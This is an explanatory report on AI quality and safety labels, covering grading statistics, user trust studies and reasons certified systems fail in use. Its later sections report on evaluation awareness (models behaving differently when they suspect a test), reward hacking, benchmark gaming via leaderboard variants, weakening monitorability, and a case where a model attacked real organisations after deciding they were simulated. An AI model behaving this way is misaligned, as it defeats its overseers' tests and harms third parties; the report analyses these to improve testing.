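According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference system comes from the safest publicly available open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A grade of "Good" means competitive with the current state of the art, which, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes, is not an absolute measure of safety. A Good chatbot can break the rules at up to 1.5 times the reference system's rate. If that rate is 2 percent, the chatbot can give 360 violating responses out of 12,000 and still be Good. If it is 0.4 percent, the limit is 72.

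The scale will also give conflicting grades if the reference system becomes safe enough. If the reference's violation rate fell to 0.05 percent, a chatbot with a rate of 0.09 percent would be Excellent by the fixed threshold but only Fair by the ratio, because it would have 1.8 times as many violations as the reference. MLCommons would need to decide which rule takes priority or tighten the threshold.

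MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports a grade for each hazard and an overall grade. The hazard grades are valuable because a chatbot could do well overall and badly on one hazard. But Excellent requires a violation rate under 0.1 percent, and if the prompts are spread evenly, each hazard has only about 1,000, so a chatbot must have no violations to earn it. By the $3/n$ rule, no violations in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent, three times the limit for Excellent.

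The safety test uses single prompts, so the grade does not cover harm that builds up over a long conversation. A separate draft benchmark measures how much a system's safety drops when users try to trick it. Its first results cover only open-weight models, all unnamed.

### Results near a boundary

Suppose a chatbot gives 9 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts. Its rate of 0.075 percent earns an Excellent. But the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.034 to 0.142 percent, so the chatbot's true rate could easily be above 0.1 percent, and another 12,000 prompts from the same source might produce a lower grade.

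One remedy is to grade the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. The chatbot can have at most 6 violations if the 95 percent bound is to be under 0.1 percent, whereas grading the observed rate allows 11. The table gives the chance of an Excellent grade under each rule, assuming independent prompts.

| True violation rate | Plain rule | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 98% | 61% |
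| 0.10% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.12% | 23% | 1% |

Under the plain rule, a chatbot that is 20 percent over the limit has almost a one-in-four chance of an Excellent. The stricter rule nearly eliminates such mistakes, but it also denies the grade to 39 percent of chatbots whose rate is half the limit. That trade-off is reasonable for a safety certificate, but the plain rule is probably good enough for an energy label, where a wrong letter wastes a little electricity.

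More testing reduces both kinds of mistake, but slowly. At an observed rate of 0.075 percent, the tester would need roughly four times as many prompts to bring the upper bound under 0.1 percent. It takes less work to print both possible grades, "Excellent or Very Good", or to print the interval next to the grade. Either option shows the uncertainty that a single grade leaves out, but loses some of the simplicity that makes grades attractive.

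None of these remedies corrects errors by the judges. MLCommons lists the automatic evaluation of subjective criteria as a source of noise. If the judging models wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, a perfect chatbot would receive about 12 violations and would often miss an Excellent grade. At rates this low, people should check every flagged response, which is feasible when there are only a dozen or so, and a sample of the unflagged ones for violations the judges missed.

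With relative grades, an error in measuring one model can change the grades of others. If the tester happens to count too few violations by the reference system, every chatbot graded against it looks worse. Testing the reference many more times than the rest would reduce this risk with little extra work.

### When too many products reach the top

The European Union's energy label, which inspired the care label, shows how grades become less informative as products improve. The original label of the 1990s ran from A to G. Appliances improved so much that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ from 2010. Before long, most models of some appliances were in these top classes, and a shopper might see nothing worse than an A+.

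A 2017 regulation restored the plain scale from A to G. New labels for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions reached shops in March 2021, and a refrigerator rated A+++ could become a C. The regulation requires the European Commission to set the thresholds high enough that it expects no product to earn an A at first, and expects most models to take at least ten years to reach that class. The Commission must review the scale when it estimates that 30 percent of the units sold are in class A, or that half are in A and B combined.

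AI models change too quickly for a ten-year scale. If the energy needed for a task halves every year, and each letter stands for a factor of two, the typical new model goes from an E to an A in four years. Fischer and colleagues propose updating the scale periodically with new reference models. This keeps the grades informative for new models, but an A from two years ago may be equivalent to a C today, and a buyer can't tell that from the letter alone.

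A label needs a date and a version. MLCommons rules require anyone who quotes a top-level AILuminate grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date of retrieval. These details matter more as buyers start to rely on the grades. In February 2026, MLCommons invited organizations to use its risk labels when assessing vendors, under an assurance programme whose specifications it plans to keep revising (MLCommons, 2026).

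### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score, a star rating hosted by Hugging Face, is meant to regrade old models at every update. It started in February 2025 with 166 models and ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. The test runs 1,000 queries ten times on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, one query at a time, and averages the energy used. Only the graphics processor's energy counts towards the stars, and text generators are graded within three size classes.

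The scheme's documentation describes two different grading rules as if they were the same. Hugging Face states that it divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and also that the 20 percent of models that use the most energy get one star and the 20 percent that use the least get five. These rules give the same grades only if the models are spread evenly across the range.

The stars on the AI Energy Score leaderboard fit the equal bands if the range is set separately for each test date. In the smallest class of text generators, the models tested in February 2025 used between 1.31 and 28.74 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, so each star covers about 5.5 watt-hours. The twelve tested in December 2025 used between 4.20 and 81.82, so each star covers about 15.5. The table shows the leaderboard's stars and the stars each model would get if either rule were applied to all 44 models together.

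| Model | Watt-hours per 1,000 queries | Tested in 2025 | Stars shown | Equal bands, all models | Equal shares of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.38 | February | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | December | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| phi-4 | 28.74 | February | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.39 | December | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| granite-4.0-h-tiny | 81.82 | December | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gemma-3-4b-pt uses 20 percent more energy than phi-4 but has four stars, while phi-4 has one. The leaderboard lists them side by side, so a reader who compares the stars will pick the less efficient model. The February models still have the stars they had in an AI Energy Score table from that month, which suggests that nobody regraded them when the December models were added. Regrading would have been easy, since the hardware is the same and the measurements are public.

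Regrading alone would not fix the scale, because a single wasteful model widens the bands. Without granite-4.0-h-tiny, the December range would end at 34.39, and gemma-3-4b-pt would drop from four stars to one. With all 44 models in one range, 42 would have four or five stars, much as refrigerators crowded the top grades before 2021. Putting an equal share of models in each band would prevent this, but it would separate models whose energy use is almost the same. Bands that each cover a fixed ratio, such as a factor of two, would suit measurements that vary this widely, and a new model would not move them.

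The stars also depend on how people use a model. Many recent models can "reason" by writing out long intermediate steps before answering. Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, reported that reasoning took 30 times as much power on average across 40 open models in the December tests. With reasoning switched on, Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 9,462 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, more than 500 times its figure in the table above. The leaderboard grades reasoning separately, and Qwen3-0.6B gets five stars there with 547 watt-hours, 19 times what phi-4 used for its one-star grade.

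## Do readers understand and trust the labels?

Letter grades are for people who will not look up how a tester calculated them. Researchers have only recently started asking such people what they think of AI labels. So far, readers like that labels are quick to use, but they often misread them, and a certificate does not reliably make them trust a system more.

### What practitioners made of two labels

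*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people about two prototype labels generated with STREP. Eight had trained models on their own data, three were experts, four used ready-made AI services and one was a beginner. Each person saw a label for MobileNetV3Small, a compact image classifier, and then one for an alternative from the EfficientNet family. The interviewers also showed them a research paper, a model card, a blog article, software documentation, a table of benchmark results and an IBM FactSheet. All of these described MobileNetV3 except the FactSheet, because IBM publishes FactSheets only for its own products.

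The interviewees found the label the quickest to use. One developer said it "helps me to land on a decision immediately", and another compared using it to shopping for a washing machine. Many still wanted the longer documents when they needed detail.

A quick decision is good only if the reader has understood the label. Fischer and colleagues counted 18 passages in the transcripts that showed confusion about robustness. One interviewee thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, as a chatbot does when it makes up facts. An image classifier cannot hallucinate in that sense because it picks from a fixed list of categories. The rating described how well the model resists pictures altered on purpose to fool it. Since "robust" has several meanings, a phrase such as "resists tampered pictures" would be harder to misread.

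Another 20 passages were about the overall grade. Even a machine learning expert had to ask how much weight accuracy and power draw had in it. Several people liked the idea of setting the weights themselves. One said that if he knew what his boss wanted, he would enter the weights on the website and print the label. That would suit a team with real priorities, but it would also let someone adjust the weights until a favourite model got the best grade.

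The colours also confused people. One person asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Several didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw the second label. Someone who finds a single label on a model's web page has nothing to compare it with, unlike a shopper who sees labels side by side. According to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, the prototype gave MobileNetV3Small an A. The grade means that the model compares well with others on a weighted mix of properties, but a buyer could easily think it means that the model is accurate. Refrigerator labels can mislead in a similar way. The EU grade allows for size, so a large refrigerator with a good grade can use more electricity than a small one with a worse grade.

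These counts are of passages rather than people, so one talkative interviewee could add several. They also include only confusion that came up in conversation. No one was asked a question with a right answer, such as which of the two models would make fewer mistakes, so a reader who was confidently wrong might have gone unnoticed.

Interviewees disagreed about who should issue labels. Many wanted an independent central authority but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried that an authority might be biased, take bribes or manipulate the labels to get better results. Others preferred open software that anyone could run to check a label.

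The sample was small and probably favourable to labels. Fischer and colleagues recruited the 16 participants through mailing lists and their own social networks, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. The researchers had also created the labels, which may have made participants more polite. Most importantly, nobody without any understanding of AI applied, although labels are supposed to help those people. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners misread this design, but they cannot show how often the public would.

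### Labels as nudges

Fischer and colleagues think their labels nudged people towards saving energy, meaning that the way the labels presented the choice steered people without taking any option away. When the interviewees described what they needed from AI in general, their comments on performance were mostly about the quality of the predictions. With the labels in front of them, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, 20 times each.

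However, the interviewers had just asked them to rate the importance of the four properties on the label, including energy. People would probably have talked more about energy after that question even without a label. A better test would give half the readers a label with energy use and half a label without it, then ask everyone to choose a model. If the first group chose more efficient models, that would show the label had affected their choices.

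If labels do work this way, leaving a property out also matters, because a reader who decides at a glance may forget to ask about it. Some interviewees wanted to see what a model would cost to run, which the prototypes did not show.

### Does a certificate raise trust?

The most encouraging result comes from a Swiss study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people with no professional experience of AI, then surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. After reading about the Digital Trust Label, an existing certificate for digital services, they rated the same uses again, supposing that the AI had earned the label.

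| Average rating | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Scharowski and colleagues emphasize that the label raised trust ratings more when the stakes were high. That may only be because those ratings started lower and had more room to rise. At both high and low stakes, the label closed about a fifth of the gap between the average trust rating and the maximum of 100.

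In a preregistered experiment, *In seal we trust*, however, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an automated adviser with no assurance, another got one certified by TÜV, a German inspection company best known for testing cars, and a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

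Average trust in the automated adviser was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Given sampling error, the certificate could have raised trust by about 0.1, but not much more. That is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, while the Swiss gains in trust were more than a quarter. The two results therefore conflict, and a larger German sample would probably not have reconciled them.

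Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behavior unconsciously, because the median investment was €65,000 with the proven adviser and €50,000 with the unassured one. This evidence is weak. The averages differed by only about €4,300, which is well within chance, and people tended to choose round numbers, so the median could change a lot if a few of them switched from one popular amount to another.

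### Why the results differ

Part of the Swiss gain may come from asking the same people twice. Someone who rates an AI system, reads about a certificate and then rates the system again can guess what the researchers hope to see. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that a label raised trust and the intention to use AI in three experiments, the first of which compared separate groups. That experiment's 128 participants were mostly young and recruited through social media, so it is weak evidence about the wider public.

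The issuer matters too. In the seal experiment, Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49 percent of answers named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organization and 5 percent a company. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought a system was. But TÜV is a familiar name in Germany, so distrust of the issuer doesn't obviously explain the investment result.

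A third possibility is a *trust tipping point*, where a seal raises trust in a doubtful product but adds nothing once people trust it enough. The Swiss figures don't fit a sharp threshold very well, since trust in low-stakes uses started at 67 and still rose.

The wording of the German experiment seems to explain the certificate's failure better. The description of the certified adviser included a warning that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, so anyone who read it had little reason to trust the adviser more. The proven adviser came with no such warning about its results, but the materials explained only briefly what a mathematical proof of software is. In the seal experiment, too, participants understood verification least of the kinds of assurance, although they wanted it most.

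People with the proven adviser rated their understanding of how it worked at 3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 with no assurance. Nobody tested whether they actually understood it better. A label could make readers feel they understand a system when they don't, which would make them less likely to ask questions.

### Trust in the wrong thing

The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, service reliability and fair treatment of users. It does not measure how often an AI system is right, so some of the Swiss interviewees warned that it could create "blind trust". Yet the median trust rating rose even for medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer is the main danger. Willingness to use AI in hiring rose from 36 to 64, but only two of the 12 interviewees said the label's "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected.

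Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers who saw a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices expected better products. A care label that reports energy use and speed could mislead buyers in the same way if they read a good grade as a promise of safety.

De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. This lower trust is fair if the unlabelled system failed the tests, but its maker may never have applied for a label. Scharowski and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell which of these happened under a voluntary scheme. Publishing failures would fix this, but makers would then be less willing to apply.

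### When more trust is a good thing

Trust is *calibrated* when people rely more on trustworthy systems than on untrustworthy ones. A label that raises trust in every system is good for sales but may not help users.

Suppose a doctor who reads scans alone is right 75 percent of the time. One AI system is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and the doctor cannot tell which of the systems' answers are wrong. The table shows how often the doctor's final answer is right.

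| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows half of the advice | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Doctor follows 60 percent of the advice | 84.0% | 66.0% |

If a certificate moves the doctor from the first row to the second with both systems, the harm it does with the worse system equals the good it does with the better one. A survey that measured only trust would count both moves as successes.

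To find out whether a label improves calibration, experimenters have to vary the quality of the system as well as the label, and count how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) use a perfectly rational buyer as a benchmark for people's choices in a simulated market, where they vary how many of the AI systems on offer are poor and how much information buyers get about them.

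Studies of labels need to measure behavior as well as ratings, because ratings can change when behavior doesn't. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) put warnings above conversations with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. The Swiss survey measured only ratings, so the gains it found may not mean that people would act differently.

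Telling people how good a system is can protect them from bad advice. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and participants didn't know its quality, they did worse than they would have without help. Their performance recovered when the researchers disclosed how effective the system was. A good system helped whether or not anyone disclosed its quality. This is the best evidence that honest information protects users, but the participants learned how well the AI did the same task they were doing, and a letter grade that combines accuracy with energy use tells users much less.

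*Certified But Imperfect* (2026) is the closest test of a certificate. In the experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation, and the system varied in whether it had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before people used the system, the certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and made them slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and the disappointment lowered their trust.

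One benefit of the certificate was that users of the unreliable system followed its correct advice more often. This counts as better calibration only if they did not also follow more of its wrong advice, since a certificate that made people follow all advice more readily would have the same effect. Because the certificate appeared on both good and bad systems, the experiment mainly tests what happens when a certificate is wrong. Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment for care labels, which would put accurate letter grades on systems of different quality and record which systems people choose and when they follow the systems' advice.

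Experience soon outweighed the certificate, which is reassuring, but people learn from experience only if failures are common enough to notice. They can also learn the wrong lesson, as in the German investment study. Some participants heard that their adviser had gained 10 percent a year and others that it had lost 3 percent. The researchers named market conditions as one of the reasons, but people still rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.4. The outcome changed opinions far more than the certificate or the proof had.

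*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much the evidence justifies. Each good answer makes users a little more confident, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that confidence. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 good answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent. For rarer failures, users depend on tests run by others, so a label should give the tested failure rate in plain words next to the grade.

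## How can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

A system can pass its tests and still fail in use if the test measures the wrong thing, conditions change afterwards, or the maker has tuned the system to the test. It can also fail if it behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the buyer uses a different model from the one that passed. Confidence bounds account for bad luck in the choice of test inputs, but not for any of these problems.

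### A score for the wrong thing

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports the claim people base on it. A high score on a test of "reasoning" is useful only if models that score well also reason well on other problems. Psychologists developed the idea because they can't check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 specialists read the ones that introduced a new benchmark.

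| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78% |
| Presents some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Uses only invented tasks | 29% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The first row is too favorable because nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks define their subject in a way that most researchers would accept. The second row is also too favorable, because it includes papers that only suggest their design captures what users want. The counts are rough as well, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

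Pupils take AIME, an American mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its questions use convenient numbers. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A test can also be too hard for an irrelevant reason. About 21 percent of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model that gets the right answer can lose marks for formatting it wrongly. A robustness test that uses a weak attack has the opposite problem, because a fragile classifier can pass it.

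The review recommends that testers define the property, measure side skills such as formatting separately, and sample questions from the whole range of tasks. At least 27 percent of the benchmarks took some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get. The most convincing evidence for a certification suite would be that models with better grades fail less often in use. If they don't, the grade measures something other than reliability in use.

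### New machines and new regions

Even a test of the right skill measures performance only under the test's conditions. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents engineering tasks with example cases they can see, then scores their work on hidden cases. Three of the strongest models would have scored 64 on the visible cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones. Agents predicted a gap of about 5.5 points. On a task that involved turning drawings into computer models of objects, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt the example cases exactly but failed on similar hidden ones.

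The worst results came from two tasks in which the conditions changed. One required a program to detect bearing faults in new machines, and the other required a program to fill gaps in satellite images of new regions. The agents knew about the change and allowed for a drop of 15 to 18 points. They forecast scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33.

Changed conditions do not always do this much damage. The average gap was 23.8 points on tasks where the hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design. Without those two tasks it was 9.0, slightly less than the 10.6 points on tasks where both sets of cases were alike. It is hard to know in advance which changes will matter, so a tester has to try them. The more the visible cases overstated an agent's results on a task, the less they helped to pick the best version (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 21 tasks).

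The best remedy is to test on inputs from the place of use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply.
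3. Have a grading model count 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies.
4. After the release, count the same misbehavior in real conversations and compare.

A test of the simulation method used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84 percent of the time. A standard set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only nine kinds of misbehavior. On those nine, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent, little better than chance. With three changes of model, this comparison includes at most 27 cases, but it is one of the few direct checks of whether a safety test predicts behavior in use.

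For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also predicted that the model would game its reward in a way OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment, including tools such as web search. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this problem, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The method also relies on what people asked the previous model, so it may miss new uses.

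Outsiders seldom have a company's conversation records, but Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A business that is buying a model can more easily run the suite on a sample of its own recent inputs. It has to rerun the suite on a new sample when those inputs change, just as a clinic with a new scanner has to recompute a conformal predictor's threshold.

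### Practising on the test

The 10.6-point gap on similar cases in *OWE-Bench* arose even though conditions did not change. The agents had adjusted their work to the examples they could see, and model makers can do the same with a public benchmark.

Sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Suppose a model can really answer a fraction $a$ of the questions, but it has memorized the answers to a fraction $c$ of them, chosen at random. Its score is then

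$$a+c(1-a)$$

A model that would score 60 percent on unseen questions scores 70 percent if it has memorized a quarter of the test. Leaked questions raise the scores of weak models most, so they also make models look more alike than they are.

Training on questions similar to a test's can raise the score as much as training on the test questions themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of the gain may be genuine, since Arena's visitors are real users, but that figure alone does not show whether the model also improved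 for people who ask different questions, such as a buyer's staff.

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 percent.

A maker can also test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the leaderboard in a single month before the release of its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With three variants, it would be about 8 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, the maker also gets a better model by choosing among them, but chance still inflates the published score.

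In the best-known case, in April 2025, Meta submitted "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena's leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model, as Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*. LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy within days and said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and announced changes to its rules.

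Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score seems more important, because a company could still test many variants over several months, three at a time. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their complaint about selection holds whatever anyone's motives, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. A new round of votes on the released model would remove the inflation.

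Secret questions, such as AILuminate's, make it harder to practise for a test, and so do programs that generate new questions for each test, such as Chaudhary and colleagues'. But secret questions gradually become less effective if a maker can submit version after version to the same ones and see the score each time.

### Systems that recognize a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. The software then adjusted the engine to pollute less than it did on the road. Regulators call such a component a *defeat device*. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on real roads. The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, so more laboratory tests would not have helped.

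Volkswagen's engineers deliberately installed software that recognized emissions tests. A language model might learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, and many recent models say that they may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models' awareness of tests as a key issue in alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

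A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave better in it. The effect on a certificate depends on two comparisons. Let $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{use}}$ be how often the model suspects a test in testing and in ordinary use. Let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be its rates of bad behavior when it does and does not suspect one. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by

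$$(q_{\text{test}}-q_{\text{use}})\,(u_{\text{no}}-u_{\text{yes}})$$

The difference is zero if the model is just as suspicious with real users, or if suspicion does not change its behavior. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, the difference is negative and the test overstates the danger.

Evidence on the second bracket is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests language models that control simulated robots. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) adds a line to a task's instructions saying the task is part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and counts how often the model cheats.

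| Source and model | What varied | Bad behavior with a suspected or announced test | Bad behavior otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Whether the model's reasoning showed suspicion | 24% | 39% |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 | Whether the instructions mentioned a benchmark | 7% | 34% |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | 53% | 57% |

If a model behaved like DeepSeek in the table and suspected a test in 90 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, its rate of unsafe behavior would be 12 percentage points higher in use than in testing. But the DeepSeek figures show only a correlation, and an obviously dangerous request may make a model both more suspicious and more careful without the suspicion causing the care. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then poured the liquid anyway because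 it guessed that the test called for it.

The Fable 5.2 experiment is better evidence of cause, because only the added line differed. However, peralice tried only one added line, in one test environment, and calls the findings, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a study by Knecht and colleagues the same year, in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

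In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated a test's purpose. A model that thinks a safety test is measuring how fast it finishes may ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

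A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of suspicion in the answers and internal calculations of six open models. A simple classifier that read the internal calculations at the most informative layer could tell a benchmark prompt from an ordinary one at least 70 percent of the time. Yet at most about 6 percent of a model's answers to benchmark prompts showed any sign of suspicion, and the prompts that looked most like tests internally were seldom the ones where the model voiced it. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and real chats, so these results do not prove that the models knew they were being tested. Still, a tester cannot treat silence as proof that a model suspects nothing. Reading a model's reasoning may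 also become a less reliable check. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model can be dangerous when it wrongly suspects that it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked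 in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

One way testers can address this is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates real working environments. Replaying real conversations also works well. Williams and colleagues found that models voiced suspicion about as often in their simulation as in real use, which makes the first bracket close to zero. But realism has limits, since Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones.

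Developers can also measure and publish how often a model suspects it is being tested and how much that suspicion changes its behavior. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model voices suspicion in safety tests and in real traffic. The effect on behavior gets less attention. Anthropic scored 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large that influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

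Finally, testers can treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model believed nothing was real. Good behavior from a suspicious model is weaker evidence. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model voiced suspicion so often. A certification suite should also be able to report "no result" instead of a grade.

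### Is it still the certified model?

A certificate applies to one version of a model, and the version in use may be different. The maker may update the model after testing, or compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. The versions can also differ from the start, as they did when the released Llama-4 Maverick was not the version on the leaderboard.

A service can change while its model name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A certificate for an online service should therefore identify those instructions as well as the model.

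A buyer can easily check that a downloaded model is the one that was certified. The certifier publishes a *hash* of the file, a short code computed from all of its contents, and the buyer computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. If even one digit of one weight has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

The customer of an online service never sees the file. If a tester has a trusted copy of the certified model, one option is to send the same prompt to both many times and compare the answers. Suppose the certified model gives a certain answer with probability $p_0$ and the model behind the service gives it with probability $p_1$. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a 90 percent chance of noticing the difference takes about

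$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

answers from the service. If the probabilities are 80 and 75 percent, that is about 720 answers. If they are 80 and 79 percent, it is about 17,000. Combining many prompts can make the check more sensitive.

Such a check can show that something has changed but not what. The pattern of answers may differ because of a replaced model, new instructions or ordinary differences in rounding between machines. Finding no difference means only that any change was too small to detect on those prompts.

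### What a signature proves

Secure hardware can link a service to its certificate more directly. LAMINATOR, built by Duddu and colleagues, signs test results inside a sealed region of a processor and can also sign each answer a service gives. Both signatures cover a hash of the model, so a customer can check that the answer came from the model that passed the test.

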